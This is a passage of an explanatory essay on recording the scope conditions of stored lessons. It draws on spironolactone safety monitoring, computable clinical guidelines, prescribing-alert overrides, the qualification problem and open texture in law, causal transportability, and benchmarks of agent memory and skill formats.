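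Prescription claims and admission records contain no blood test results, so the Ontario study couldn't establish how many of these patients RALES would have excluded. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which spironolactone prescriptions rose sevenfold and 31% of the patients had creatinine or potassium above the RALES limits. Giordano (2006), in *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure*, notes that the trial set out specific parameters for treatment and that the guidelines of the time were similar, so the scope had been recorded when doctors prescribed outside it.

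Scotland had a different experience. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, suspected that doctors in Tayside, a region with about 400,000 patients, managed the risk better than those in Ontario. Their records included blood tests. The first two rows below cover the same kind of patient as the Ontario table, and the last covers everyone in Tayside who took spironolactone:

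| | Early 1999 | Late 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone use per 100 patients | 19.8 | 70.1 | 61.3 |
| Potassium above 6 mmol/l, per 100 patients | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Potassium tests | 5,246 | 10,534 | 17,649 |

Spironolactone use more than tripled among the heart failure patients, yet dangerous potassium levels became less common. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed rare, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001.

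Tayside's size can't explain this. At Ontario's rate of extra admissions, and assuming about a sixth of its people were 66 or over, Tayside would have had nearly 30 more admissions a year, or about seven a quarter. One might expect even more, since a larger share of heart failure patients took the drug in Tayside than in Ontario.

Wei and colleagues credit monitoring. In early 1999, Tayside's 1,018 spironolactone patients had about five potassium tests each in six months. By late 2001 there were 2,067 patients, and they still averaged about five tests each. Mild cases of raised potassium increased but severe ones didn't, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 patients whose potassium exceeded 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug and another 6% took a lower dose.

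This explanation is plausible but unproven. The study didn't compare testing rates in the two places or adjust for other differences between patients. Tayside's doctors also knew the drug better. A fifth of the comparable patients were already taking it before the results came out, and local researchers had been studying it as a treatment for high blood pressure. Experienced prescribers may order more tests and also choose patients and doses more carefully.

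Even in Tayside, many of the patients who developed high potassium had poor kidney function. Among heart failure patients with potassium above 6 mmol/l, 76% had an earlier creatinine reading above 220 µmol/l, which is almost exactly the RALES limit converted to these units. Some may have been over the limit when they started the drug, and others may have crossed it later as their kidney function worsened. The trial's dose was 25 mg a day, according to NEJM, but a quarter of Tayside's heart failure patients took more than 50 mg.

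RALES monitored changes in its patients by testing their potassium every four weeks for the first twelve weeks and less often afterwards. These tests helped make the treatment safe, but a summary that names only the drug and the illness leaves them out. The military lesson about air traffic controllers similarly left out the build-up of flights.

### Conditions to check during treatment

A patient can be eligible for spironolactone on Monday but ineligible by Friday, after a stomach upset dehydrates him and strains his kidneys. A doctor who checks the list of conditions only once will miss this change. *Asbru* (Miksch, Shahar and Johnson, 1997) describes a language, designed by researchers in Vienna, Stanford and Newcastle, in which a guideline's conditions remain active while the treatment continues. The same researchers developed the language further in *The Asgaard Project* (Shahar, Miksch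 and Johnson, 1998).

In Asbru, a treatment is called a plan and can have up to six kinds of condition. The main example is a Stanford guideline for diabetes that develops in pregnancy and doesn't yet need insulin. The last column below applies the same scheme to spironolactone. The starting limits in that column come from RALES, and the other limits are only for illustration.

| Condition | What it does | Diabetes in pregnancy | Spironolactone |
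|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Must already hold for the plan to be applicable | Pregnant, with a glucose test result of 140 to 200 mg/dl | Severe heart failure, potassium up to 5.0 mmol/l and creatinine up to 2.5 mg/dl |
| Setup | Someone must bring it about before the plan starts | The patient has completed the glucose test | The patient has had a blood test this week |
| Suspend | Pauses the plan | Blood glucose high for at least four days | Potassium above 5.5 |
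| Reactivate | Resumes a paused plan | Blood glucose normal or only slightly high | Potassium back to 5.0 or below |
| Abort | Ends the plan early | Signs that the patient needs insulin | Potassium above 6.0 |
| Complete | Ends the plan when its work is done | Delivery | None, because treatment is long-term |

Here is how the diabetes plan might run for a woman who scores 165 on the glucose test 25 weeks after conception:

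1. She meets the filter and setup conditions, so the plan starts. It consists of monitoring her glucose, managing her diet and watching for signs that she needs insulin.
2. Her glucose becomes high on day 10. The plan continues, because one high day isn't enough to suspend it.
3. After four days of high glucose, the program suspends the plan.
4. On day 16 her glucose is only slightly high, and the plan resumes.
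5. On day 30 she shows signs of needing insulin. The program aborts the plan, since diet alone can no longer control her diabetes.

Each condition that applies during treatment includes how often to check it, which in this guideline is every 24 hours. The interval is part of the scope, because even a precise limit, such as 5.5 mmol/l for potassium, can go unenforced for four weeks if a doctor checks it only once a month.

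A doctor can't act to meet a filter condition, such as pregnancy, but can meet a setup condition, such as having a potassium result, by ordering a test. A system with only one kind of condition has to treat a missing potassium result as a pass, which is dangerous, or as a fail, which denies the drug to patients who would benefit. With a setup condition, the system can request the test and postpone the decision.

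Asbru also records the guideline's aims. Suppose a patient with diabetes has high blood glucose at bedtime for the second time in a week. The guideline recommends more insulin before dinner, but the doctor recommends eating less bread. Shahar and colleagues point out that both serve the guideline's aim of avoiding more than two such episodes a week, so a program that has the aim recorded can accept the doctor's choice. To do so, it also needs information on how insulin and food affect glucose, much as CHEF needed rules about how ingredients behave when cooked. The researchers built a program that runs Asbru plans, but their papers demonstrate the language on examples and don't measure whether it improves care.

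### Conditions precise enough to check

A program can only monitor a condition that somebody has stated precisely. In 2005, Richard Shiffman and colleagues published a checklist for finding recommendations that would be hard to put into practice. One of its criteria, *decidability*, requires a recommendation to state the conditions for acting precisely enough that different doctors would agree on whether a patient meets them. A guideline would meet this criterion by specifying "creatinine no higher than 2.5 mg/dl" instead of "adequate kidney function."

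A condition with a clear yes-or-no answer can still be a poor guide to who will benefit. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail woman of 85 with a level of 2.0 may have weaker kidneys than a muscular man of 50 with 2.5. Both are within the RALES limit, but the drug would be riskier for her. Replacing the number with "kidneys strong enough to clear potassium" would state the reason for the limit but, like the age correction, would make it harder to check.

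Asbru had several rivals. The Guideline Interchange Format, or GLIF, was meant for sharing guidelines between institutions. *GLIF3* (Peleg, Boxwala and colleagues, 2000) describes the format's second version as a flowchart whose steps are clinical actions and decisions. PROforma, developed in London, builds a guideline from plans, actions, decisions and enquiries, which are requests for missing information. Each option in a decision has arguments for and against it. A GLIF author can therefore represent poor kidney function as a branch that leads away from spironolactone, whereas a PROforma author can record it as an argument against the drug, which stronger arguments may outweigh. PROforma's arguments resemble the factors in models of legal reasoning.

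The groups behind six of these languages each encoded parts of the same two guidelines, on chronic cough and high blood pressure. *CIG Comparison*, a website about the exercise, reports that the groups agreed on how to organize plans and express conditions. They differed most in how they modelled decisions and goals, so a guideline's scope could be easier to translate between languages than its way of weighing reasons.

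People also encode guidelines differently when they use the same language. In 1998, Vimla Patel and colleagues asked physicians and computer scientists at three sites to encode a guideline on encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function, in GLIF. The versions differed in content as well as structure. The physicians used their knowledge of the disease to add information that the text didn't contain. The computer scientists kept closer to the wording and added mainly what GLIF's logic required. When the two groups worked together, their versions became more consistent.

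The physicians' additions show that the guideline left out conditions its writers expected any doctor to supply. A program that follows the text literally will therefore apply the guideline too widely. But each physician's additions are one person's interpretation, and the guideline's writers may not agree with them. Anyone who asks a language model to extract conditions from an old lesson faces the same tradeoff, since copying only the stated conditions may miss some, and inferring others may add ones the writer did not intend.

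*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of programs that help to produce guidelines. One rule-based program scored 82 out of 100 at extracting actions from guideline text, but 72 at extracting the patient states in which to take them. The score combines the share of items the program found with the share of its findings that were right. In other studies, programs that checked the logic of encoded guidelines found contradictions and gaps in patient coverage that human reviewers had missed. None of the 47 studies demonstrated a validated system that worked from the medical literature to a finished guideline in a real guideline programme.

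Current work is moving from GLIF and similar formats towards FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, maintained by the organization HL7. A guideline in FHIR can use the same data fields as the patient's record, so "potassium above 5.0" refers to a test result in that record. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024) describes how to encode a guideline this way. HL7 wants guideline developers to publish one computer-readable version, because hospitals can introduce errors and inconsistencies when each translates the text itself. Version 2.0.0, a standard for trial use, dates from November 2024 and was still current in August 2026.

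A 2025 checklist is meant to improve a guideline's text before anyone encodes it. *Development of computable guidelines* adds nine items to an existing list of good practice from the Guidelines International Network (GIN) and McMaster University. Under the checklist, panels should include specialists in health data from the start, define the patients, settings and users that the guideline covers, and word each recommendation as an if-then statement whose conditions a doctor can clearly observe. The team consulted 25 guideline developers and data experts and found strong support, but has not yet tested the checklist in practice, so it is unknown whether following it would lead different hospitals to encode a guideline more consistently.

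HL7 includes an earlier version of the list in its standard as the *GIN McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Computable Guidelines*. Both versions offer a template of the form "if (x AND y OR z), make recommendation N", which is itself ambiguous. Let x be severe heart failure, y be potassium of 5.0 or below, and z be a clinic that can test potassium every week:

- Read as (x AND y) OR z, the rule recommends spironolactone to everyone whose clinic can test weekly, including people with healthy hearts.
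- Read as x AND (y OR z), it recommends the drug to people with severe heart failure if their potassium is low enough or their clinic can test weekly.

A doctor would see that the first reading is absurd, but the conditions would have that meaning in many programming languages, which apply AND before OR. One item on Shiffman's checklist is whether the logical relationship between conditions is clear, and a pair of brackets would make it clear here.

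### Other illnesses and other medicines

A guideline can state precisely when it applies and still leave out something that matters for the patient. Most guidelines cover one disease, while many older patients have several. In 2005, Cynthia Boyd and colleagues examined guidelines for nine common chronic diseases and found that most didn't discuss how their recommendations applied to older people with several illnesses. They then applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease. She would have needed 12 medicines, costing $406 a month, and a complicated daily routine of other measures. Some recommendations could have interfered with one another.

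Siobhan Dumbreck and colleagues counted such conflicts in 12 British national guidelines in 2015. They compared the medicines recommended for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure with the other 11 guidelines in each case:

| Guideline | Potentially serious conflicts with another illness | Potentially serious conflicts with another guideline's medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 133 |
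| Depression | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 111 |

Chronic kidney disease was the other illness in 27 of the 32 conflicts for diabetes and in all of those for depression and heart failure. The guidelines themselves mentioned few of the conflicts in the table. These are counts of possible interactions, not of patients harmed, and a doctor would know about some of them anyway. Still, a guideline that can't list every combination of illnesses could at least add kidney function to the conditions for following its advice, because kidney disease accounts for most of the conflicts with other illnesses.

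The table also shows that correct recommendations can conflict. Two guidelines may cover the same patient and recommend medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together. A guideline's criteria for when it applies can detect this only if they refer to the treatment started under the other guideline as well as the patient's illnesses. An agent that retrieves several lessons at once can have the same problem.

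### When doctors override an alert

Many hospitals try to catch such conflicts with software that warns a doctor who is about to prescribe a risky medicine. The alert is a stored lesson with a recorded scope, and the doctor can override it. Tahmina Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

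The second range is so wide because alerts differ. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts to doctors who treated outpatients in the United States. The doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides in a sample to be appropriate. Allergy and kidney alerts had nearly the same override rate, but the overrides were usually right for one and usually wrong for the other. The last two columns below follow from the first two, on the assumption that the sample was typical:

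| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Rightly overridden, of all alerts | Wrongly overridden, of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has an allergy | 77% | 92% | 71% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 9% | 69% |

The conditions for the allergy alerts were too broad. A record may list an allergy because a drug once upset the patient's stomach, or because nobody updated it after the patient took the drug safely. Most kidney alerts were right, but doctors ignored them anyway. A hospital that looked only at override rates would conclude that both kinds of alert needed narrowing, but narrowing the kidney alerts would remove warnings that patients needed.

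Reviewers can misjudge an override because they work from the patient's record and may not know what the doctor knew. But their judgements do seem to correlate with harm. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a medicine followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and about 3 of every 100 appropriate ones.

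One common explanation for the ignored kidney alerts is that a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless warnings stops reading the useful ones. If so, an alert whose condition is too broad appears for the wrong patients and also makes doctors less likely to follow better alerts. Override counts alone can't confirm this, since a doctor may also override an alert because they are in a hurry or disagree with the advice.

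An alert about spironolactone can be too broad. Taking the drug with an ACE inhibitor can cause fatal hyperkalaemia, but both are standard treatments for severe heart failure. A warning triggered by the two names would appear for every patient whose doctor combined them as recommended. It would be more useful if it appeared only when the patient's last potassium or creatinine result was above the RALES limit, or when there was no recent result.

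## Whether a list of conditions can be complete

Adding the potassium and creatinine limits would improve the spironolactone alert, but a doctor could probably still think of a patient for whom it would be wrong. The same seems true of most written conditions. An argument that this matters runs as follows:

1. Any recorded list of conditions is finite.
2. For any finite list, some situation satisfies the list and yet makes the lesson wrong.
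3. Such situations occur often enough to matter.
4. Therefore, nobody should rely on a recorded list alone.

The first premise is true, but a single condition can cover many cases. For example, "the request includes the threshold" covers any column and any number. A writer can make a list complete by adding "and nothing else is wrong", but an agent can't check that clause on a new task. The argument is therefore about lists of conditions that an agent can check.

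### Why lists run out

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, met this difficulty when he tried to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic. In his example, a rowing boat will take people across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken and fit each other, and so on. The list of qualifications would become impractically long, and a reader could still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

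McCarthy illustrates this in *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1996), part of the online version of a 1980 paper. In the puzzle, six people have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. McCarthy imagines someone who hears the solution and objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. After the puzzle-setter rules out both, the objector suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a related problem with the meaning of words. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he argues that we can't foresee all the conditions in which we will use a term, so something we haven't considered may always turn out to matter. He called this *open texture*. It differs from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "bald", where people know in advance that there will be borderline cases. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that meets every test for being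 a goldfinch and then explodes. "Goldfinch" had seemed precise, but nobody would know whether to call this bird one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. His 1958 example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles and roller skates is debatable. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working military truck that a group of patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck seems to be a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the park should exclude it.

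Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because it is debatable whether an immobile truck is still a vehicle. A railway station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. He is certainly asleep, so the rule's wording clearly covers him and only the result is wrong. Lessons often fail this way. The club's request for members aged at least 18 fits the wording of the age correction, but the correction gives the wrong rows because the column counts years of life.

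A *defeasible* rule normally holds but gives way to exceptions. Hart later claimed that every legal rule is defeasible and that nobody can list its exceptions in advance. Schauer considers this a mistake because, although common-law judges may add exceptions as cases arise, a legal system can also forbid its officials to add any and accept some bad results. This is an objection to Hart's view of what officials may do, but it doesn't weaken the second premise, since the bad results still occur.

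### Where a list can be complete

These examples support the second premise for everyday life and law, but not for every domain. Schauer notes in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that open texture doesn't seem to affect closed sets, such as the US Supreme Court justices who served before 1981. All of them were men, and no future appointment can change that. Waismann's idea was about empirical concepts, as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains, so it does not apply to a term that mathematicians define completely, such as "prime number".

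The age query can also be made into a closed problem. Suppose every row stores a person's current age in completed years, and the request is for exactly the rows where that age is *n* or more. Then `age >= n` is right for every possible table and every *n*, because the database language defines `>=` to select those rows. The second premise is false here. The column that counts years of life is not a counterexample, because it doesn't store age in completed years.

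The difficulty returns when an agent has to decide whether a real database fits that description. A column called `age` might hold each person's age at registration, or use 99 for people whose age is unknown, and it would be hard to list every other way it might not contain current ages. A list can therefore be complete for the formal problem, while checking that the formal problem matches the real one remains open-ended. Good documentation makes this check much easier, for instance if it gives the column's units and update frequency.

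The third premise is a matter of fact, and the answer varies by domain. Boats do leak, but sea monsters don't swallow them. How often is too often depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a lesson gains one point when it is right and loses $L$ points when it is wrong, and that it is wrong in a share $p$ of the situations that satisfy its conditions. Following it pays on average if

$$(1 - p) > pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{1 + L}.$$

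When a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, a lesson is worth following if it is wrong less than about 9% of the time. When a mistake does a thousand times as much harm, the limit is about 0.1%. The pathology laboratory added new rules in about 0.3% of cases. If its staff noticed every gap, that rate would be tolerable at the 9% limit but not at the 0.1% limit.

A rate measured in one place may also not hold in another. Columns that count years of life may be very rare across all databases, but an agent that starts working for the club will encounter one in every request about a member's age.

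### Acting until an exception turns up

*Default reasoning* accepts that the list is incomplete but allows an agent to act on it until the agent learns of an exception. McCarthy's version is called *circumscription*. Its rules include a general clause for anything that might go wrong, so a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. For the age correction, such a rule might be

$$\text{Inclusive}(q) \land \neg\text{Abnormal}(q) \rightarrow \text{use } {\ge},$$

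where $q$ is a request. The agent then assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply that it is:

1. The agent knows only that the request includes the threshold. Nothing it knows makes the request abnormal, so it uses `>=`.
2. It then reads that the column counts years of life, and it has a rule that such requests are abnormal. It withdraws its conclusion.

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion that followed from the old ones. Default reasoning lacks this property, so it is called *nonmonotonic*. Its advantage is that "abnormal" can include exceptions nobody has named yet, so exceptions can be added later without changing the rule.

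To use the method, someone must still specify which facts count as exceptions, and someone must notice those facts. An agent that never reads the column's description will conclude that nothing is wrong. McCarthy recognizes this risk, writing that one can treat the assumption as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but that someone sitting by a real river should treat it as a conjecture. In McCarthy (1996), *Circumscription*, he adds that a program could carry out its plan immediately or first look for facts that might change it. It makes sense for the program to look longer when a mistake would do more harm.

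McCarthy doubts that probabilities could serve this purpose instead, because nobody has a meaningful probability for a bridge in the puzzle, and people think of the normal situation before any odd possibility. His argument is persuasive for a single puzzle but less so for an agent that answers thousands of database requests, because the agent can count how often a lesson fails without listing the possible reasons. Horty's ranking of reasons is more cautious than default reasoning, because any new fact that favors the other side frees a court from the precedent.

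### When an imperfect rule beats judgement

An agent free to recognize exceptions may see some where there are none, and Schauer defends rules on this basis. A minimum driving age of 16 stops some responsible 15-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless older people to drive. Officials who could ignore the rule whenever it seemed wrong would correct some of these errors but misjudge some cases that the rule gets right. Schauer asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten.

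Those numbers could arise if the rule is wrong in 6 of 1,000 cases, and an official who may depart from it spots 4 of the 6 but also sees an exception in 8 of the 994 cases where the rule was right. She misses 2 exceptions and departs wrongly 8 times, so she makes 10 mistakes. To beat the rule while still spotting 4 exceptions, she would have to depart wrongly in fewer than 4 of the 994 cases, or about 0.4%. Her judgement has to be more accurate when true exceptions are rarer.

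This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Schauer's own test multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm they do, so an official should have more freedom to depart from a rule if a missed exception could kill someone and a needless departure would do little harm.

The most serious objection is that a careful official can take her own fallibility into account. If she departs from the rule only when she is sure, she might correct two of the six errors and make no new ones, leaving four. That is fewer than she would make by always following the rule, and fewer than the less careful official makes. Schauer replies that people tend to underestimate how often they are wrong, so her feeling of certainty is unreliable too. Whoever designs the system may be right to stop her from acting on her best judgement, even if she is right to act on it.

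He also proposes a compromise in which judges follow a rule unless a quick "peek" at the wider facts reveals a very strong reason not to. Gerald Postema objected that this amounts to the careful official's method. Schauer answers that his judge, unlike the careful official, can't decide how much weight the rule deserves. But the compromise still works only if the judge is good at telling strong reasons from weak ones.

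Whether rules or judgement work better therefore has to be tested, and the answer can differ within one profession. In Nanji and colleagues' study of prescribing alerts, reviewers approved 92% of doctors' overrides for allergies but only 12% of those for kidney problems. By this measure, hospitals should trust doctors' judgement on allergy alerts and restrict it on kidney alerts.

An agent has some reason to defer to a lesson it wrote earlier, even though it can now see facts that weren't present then. It may have written the lesson after a verifier revealed the right answer, and it has no such result when it begins a new task. Schauer concedes that rules have little or no role where one person both makes and applies them, but that concession may not apply to an agent in this position.

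### Stating conditions as causes

Conditions that name a cause might also have fewer exceptions than conditions that name a surface feature. The condition derived from an explanation of the age query, for example, didn't depend on the table's name. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a different population that they can only observe, and call such a result *transportable*.

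In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. With made-up numbers, the trial might show this:

| Age group | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Effect | Share in Los Angeles | Share in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70% | 60% | +10 points | 80% | 20% |
| Older | 45% | 50% | −5 points | 20% | 80% |

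The average effect in Los Angeles is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7 points. If each age group responds in the same way in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results by New York's ages, which gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. The treatment helps on average in one city and does harm in the other, although the age-specific effects are identical. The general formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

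Here $y$ is recovery, $z$ is the age group, and the star marks New York. The term $do(x)$ means that researchers assign treatment $x$ instead of observing who chooses it. The formula predicts that 50% of New Yorkers would recover with the treatment and 52% without it.

Reweighting can go wrong if the researchers use a feature that only accompanies the cause. Suppose they recorded people's language proficiency but not their age, and that proficiency has no effect on recovery. In Los Angeles, all the older people are highly proficient and none of the younger ones are, so the trial shows an effect of −5 points for highly proficient people and +10 for the rest. Suppose New York now has the same mix of ages as Los Angeles, but half of its younger people are highly proficient too. Then 60% of New Yorkers are highly proficient, and reweighting gives 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1 point. The true effect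 is +7, as in Los Angeles, because the mix of ages is the same.

If New Yorkers were more proficient because they were older, +1 would be correct. Both explanations fit the same data on treatment, recovery and proficiency, so the researchers can't choose between them without knowing why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a *selection diagram*, which has arrows from causes to effects and a mark on every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. If a variable is unmarked, its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a given diagram allows a result to be transported and, if so, finding the formula.

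The method therefore requires knowing in advance the effect in each group, the mix of groups in the new population, and which mechanisms the two populations share. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that the last requirement is demanding. If every mechanism might differ, the trial is no help with the new population. Causes generalize further than surface features, but only for someone who knows that they work the same way in both populations.

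### A nutrition programme that failed to travel

In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes what can happen without such knowledge. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food and health care. It covered rural districts with about 9 million people, and malnutrition fell significantly. World Bank evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the area.

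In 1995 the World Bank backed a similar project in Bangladesh. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank based the design on Tamil Nadu's with little effort to adapt it. After six years, Save the Children UK found that malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere, even though caregivers there knew more about feeding children.

Cartwright gives two main reasons. Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. The project also taught mothers, who often didn't make the decisions, because men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh and the mother-in-law runs the women's work in a sizeable minority of households.

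She then looks for a principle that could be true in both places. "Teaching mothers and supplying food improves children's nutrition" held in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. She replaces "supplying food" with "giving children extra food" to account for the diverted meals. In her final version, knowledge improves a child's nutrition if the person who has it gives the child extra food, controls what the family buys and how it shares out food, and puts the child's interests first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu generally met this description, but many in Bangladesh did not. As with the column called `age`, the general condition may be sound, but someone has to find out who or what satisfies it locally.

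Cartwright's principle is incomplete, even though it explains the failure in hindsight, which is easier than predicting it. White and Masset (2007), who evaluated the project, found that it often didn't reach the people it was meant for, and that women lacked the time and resources to follow its advice. A woman could meet every clause of the principle and still have no time to prepare extra meals. So the second premise also applies to lists of causes.

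The planners could have anticipated some of these problems. Cartwright reports that White learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological literature. The Tamil Nadu programme also began with intensive analysis, which *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver 2002) lists among the reasons for its success. The Bangladesh project copied the resulting design but needed its own study of who buys, cooks and shares out the food.

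### What a stored reason adds

A planner might expect the nutrition project to work because it supplies food, so the child eats more and grows better. Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, points out that each step in such a chain depends on assumptions about the setting. A planner who knows the chain can ask whether a child in Bangladesh will eat more, but one who knows only that the project suits poor rural families has no reason to ask, because Bangladesh meets that condition.

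A stored reason can therefore help someone recognize an exception that nobody recorded. Decision Science News suggests that the rule against vehicles is meant to keep park visitors safe. A truck displayed on a pedestal as a memorial doesn't endanger them the way a moving car does, so a park keeper who knows the rule's purpose can allow it even if the rule doesn't mention memorials.

The age correction could have a record like this:

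- **Lesson:** use `>=` with the threshold.
- **Use condition:** the request includes the threshold.
- **Exception:** the column counts years of life.
- **Reason:** someone who has just turned 18 belongs in the result, and the column stores 18 for that person.

Suppose a database stores people's ages at registration. Someone who registered at 17 and has since turned 18 is still recorded as 17, so `>= 18` leaves that person out. The use condition holds and the exception doesn't apply, but the agent can notice the problem because the second half of the reason is false. The agent can also use the reason to repair a query. In the club's database, the exception only rules out `>= 18`, but from the reason the agent can work out that it needs the value for someone who has just turned 18, which is 19, and so write `>= 19`.

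Reasons have drawbacks too. A program can check many conditions, but applying a reason takes a reader who understands it, so it again depends on the fallible judgement that worried Schauer. The reason may also be false. If the agent had recorded that `>` doesn't work properly on columns of numbers, it would replace `>` even when a request excludes the threshold.

An agent can limit these risks by following the recorded conditions by default and consulting the lesson's reason when a task looks unusual or a mistake would have serious consequences. Wrongly applying a lesson can do more harm than wrongly withholding it, so the agent should also be more confident before extending a lesson beyond its conditions than before withholding one whose reason seems not to hold.

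## What agent memories record about scope, and whether it helps

An agent can check a lesson's conditions only if its memory contains them, and many memory systems have no specific place to record them. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much difference recording them makes.

### Five ways to store a lesson

Reflexion (2023) asks a model to write a short reflection on an attempt and shows it that text on later attempts. ExpeL (2024) extracts more general rules from many attempts, and the model edits and votes on the rules as it goes. Both systems store free text, so a lesson includes its conditions only if the model happens to write them down. ReasoningBank (2026) adds some structure by giving each strategy a title, a description and a body.

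Skills depend more on their descriptions. An agent usually decides whether to load a skill after reading a line or two of description, so the description serves as both an index entry and a condition for use.

Two newer designs let a program enforce the scope. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with one slot for each family of tasks, and the program supplies a slot's skill only for tasks in that family. Pu and colleagues' CounterMem stores a lesson's conditions in a separate field.

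The age correction might look like this in each format. The last entry follows Pu and colleagues' own example, and the others are illustrations.

| Format | Entry | Where the scope is |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reflection | I used `>` and left out people who are exactly 18. Next time I should check the boundary. | Nowhere, except by implication |
| Strategy item | **Title:** Check boundary values. **Description:** Threshold queries can leave out the boundary row. **Content:** Compare the operator with the wording of the question. | Partly in the description |
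| Skill | **Description:** Use when a request sets a lower limit and includes the limit itself. **Steps:** Find the comparison, change `>` to `>=`, run the query. | In the description |
| Family slot | **Slot:** inclusive lower limits. **Skill:** Write the comparison with `>=`. | In the slot, and in whatever assigns tasks to slots |
| Condition field | **Situation:** A numeric threshold may omit its boundary value. **Change:** `age > 18` to `age >= 18`. **Condition:** The question asks for "at least" the threshold, and the column and number have compatible types. | In its own field |

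Any of these formats can hold a condition. Even the reflection could add that the question said "at least". A separate field makes the model consider whether the lesson has a condition when writing it, and lets a program test that condition before the agent sees the advice. But if the model writes "none" in that field, CounterMem treats the correction as applying everywhere, even if the model overlooked a condition.

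### The case for removing context

In their survey of agent memory, Luo and colleagues take a nearly opposite view of what makes a good lesson. They divide the field's development into three stages, called storage, reflection and experience. Storage records what the agent did, reflection corrects or comments on a single run, and experience compares many similar runs to extract general rules. A reflection stays tied to its original task, whereas the rules from the experience stage are "detached from any specific scenario" and can guide an agent in situations it has never met.

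Their reasons are practical. Memories that depend on context tend to be fragmentary, so it takes a lot of effort to find them and work out how they apply to a new task. Agents also tend to imitate successful runs, so even a corrected record of one run can mislead them when the context changes slightly. For example, the stored lesson "use `age >= 18` on the people table" doesn't help an agent find orders worth at least 50, and the agent may copy it when asked for people strictly older than 18.

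This is a good argument for removing the table and the column from the lesson, but not for removing "at least". Explanation-based generalization makes the same distinction. The rule "If the request includes the threshold, use `>=`" is detached from any scenario but still has a condition. Luo and colleagues' account allows such rules, since one technique they list compares successful and failed runs to find the boundaries of a policy. But a model told to generalize may delete the condition along with the incidental details.

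Luo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks barely test this kind of abstraction. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does test it, with 180 tasks in 30 families. In each family, an agent first attempts three related tasks, and a separate model call turns the record of those attempts and the test feedback into skills. The agent then attempts three harder tasks with the skills frozen. One hides the need for the skill in a broader request, another offers a tempting shortcut, and the third requires several skills together.

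Across ten model configurations, agents that read the raw records of earlier attempts often did better than agents that read skills distilled from them. Lei and colleagues suggest that distillation discards contextual and procedural cues that agents need for later tasks. That is plausible, but raw records also contain more worked detail than skills, so we can't tell from this comparison whether missing information about when a skill applies caused the difference.

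Agents in the benchmark didn't consistently benefit from skills, even when they started with a useful but incomplete skill and updated it after every attempt. On the 90 harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.2% without skills and 36.7% with them, a gain of four tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 35.6% to 33.3%, a loss of two.

### One lesson, three different audiences

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of a lesson's scope from that of its content. Their agent repairs small faulty programs from nine families, such as boundary conditions, ordering and rotation. Each run, or "stream", has 12 rounds. In each round, the agent attempts four repairs, an editor model uses the feedback to propose a new skill of at most 360 characters, and a gate compares the old and new skills on four other tasks. The agent and the editor both use Qwen3-Coder-Next. Before the first round and after every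 round, the researchers score the agent on hidden tests from all nine families. These scores never influence the skills.

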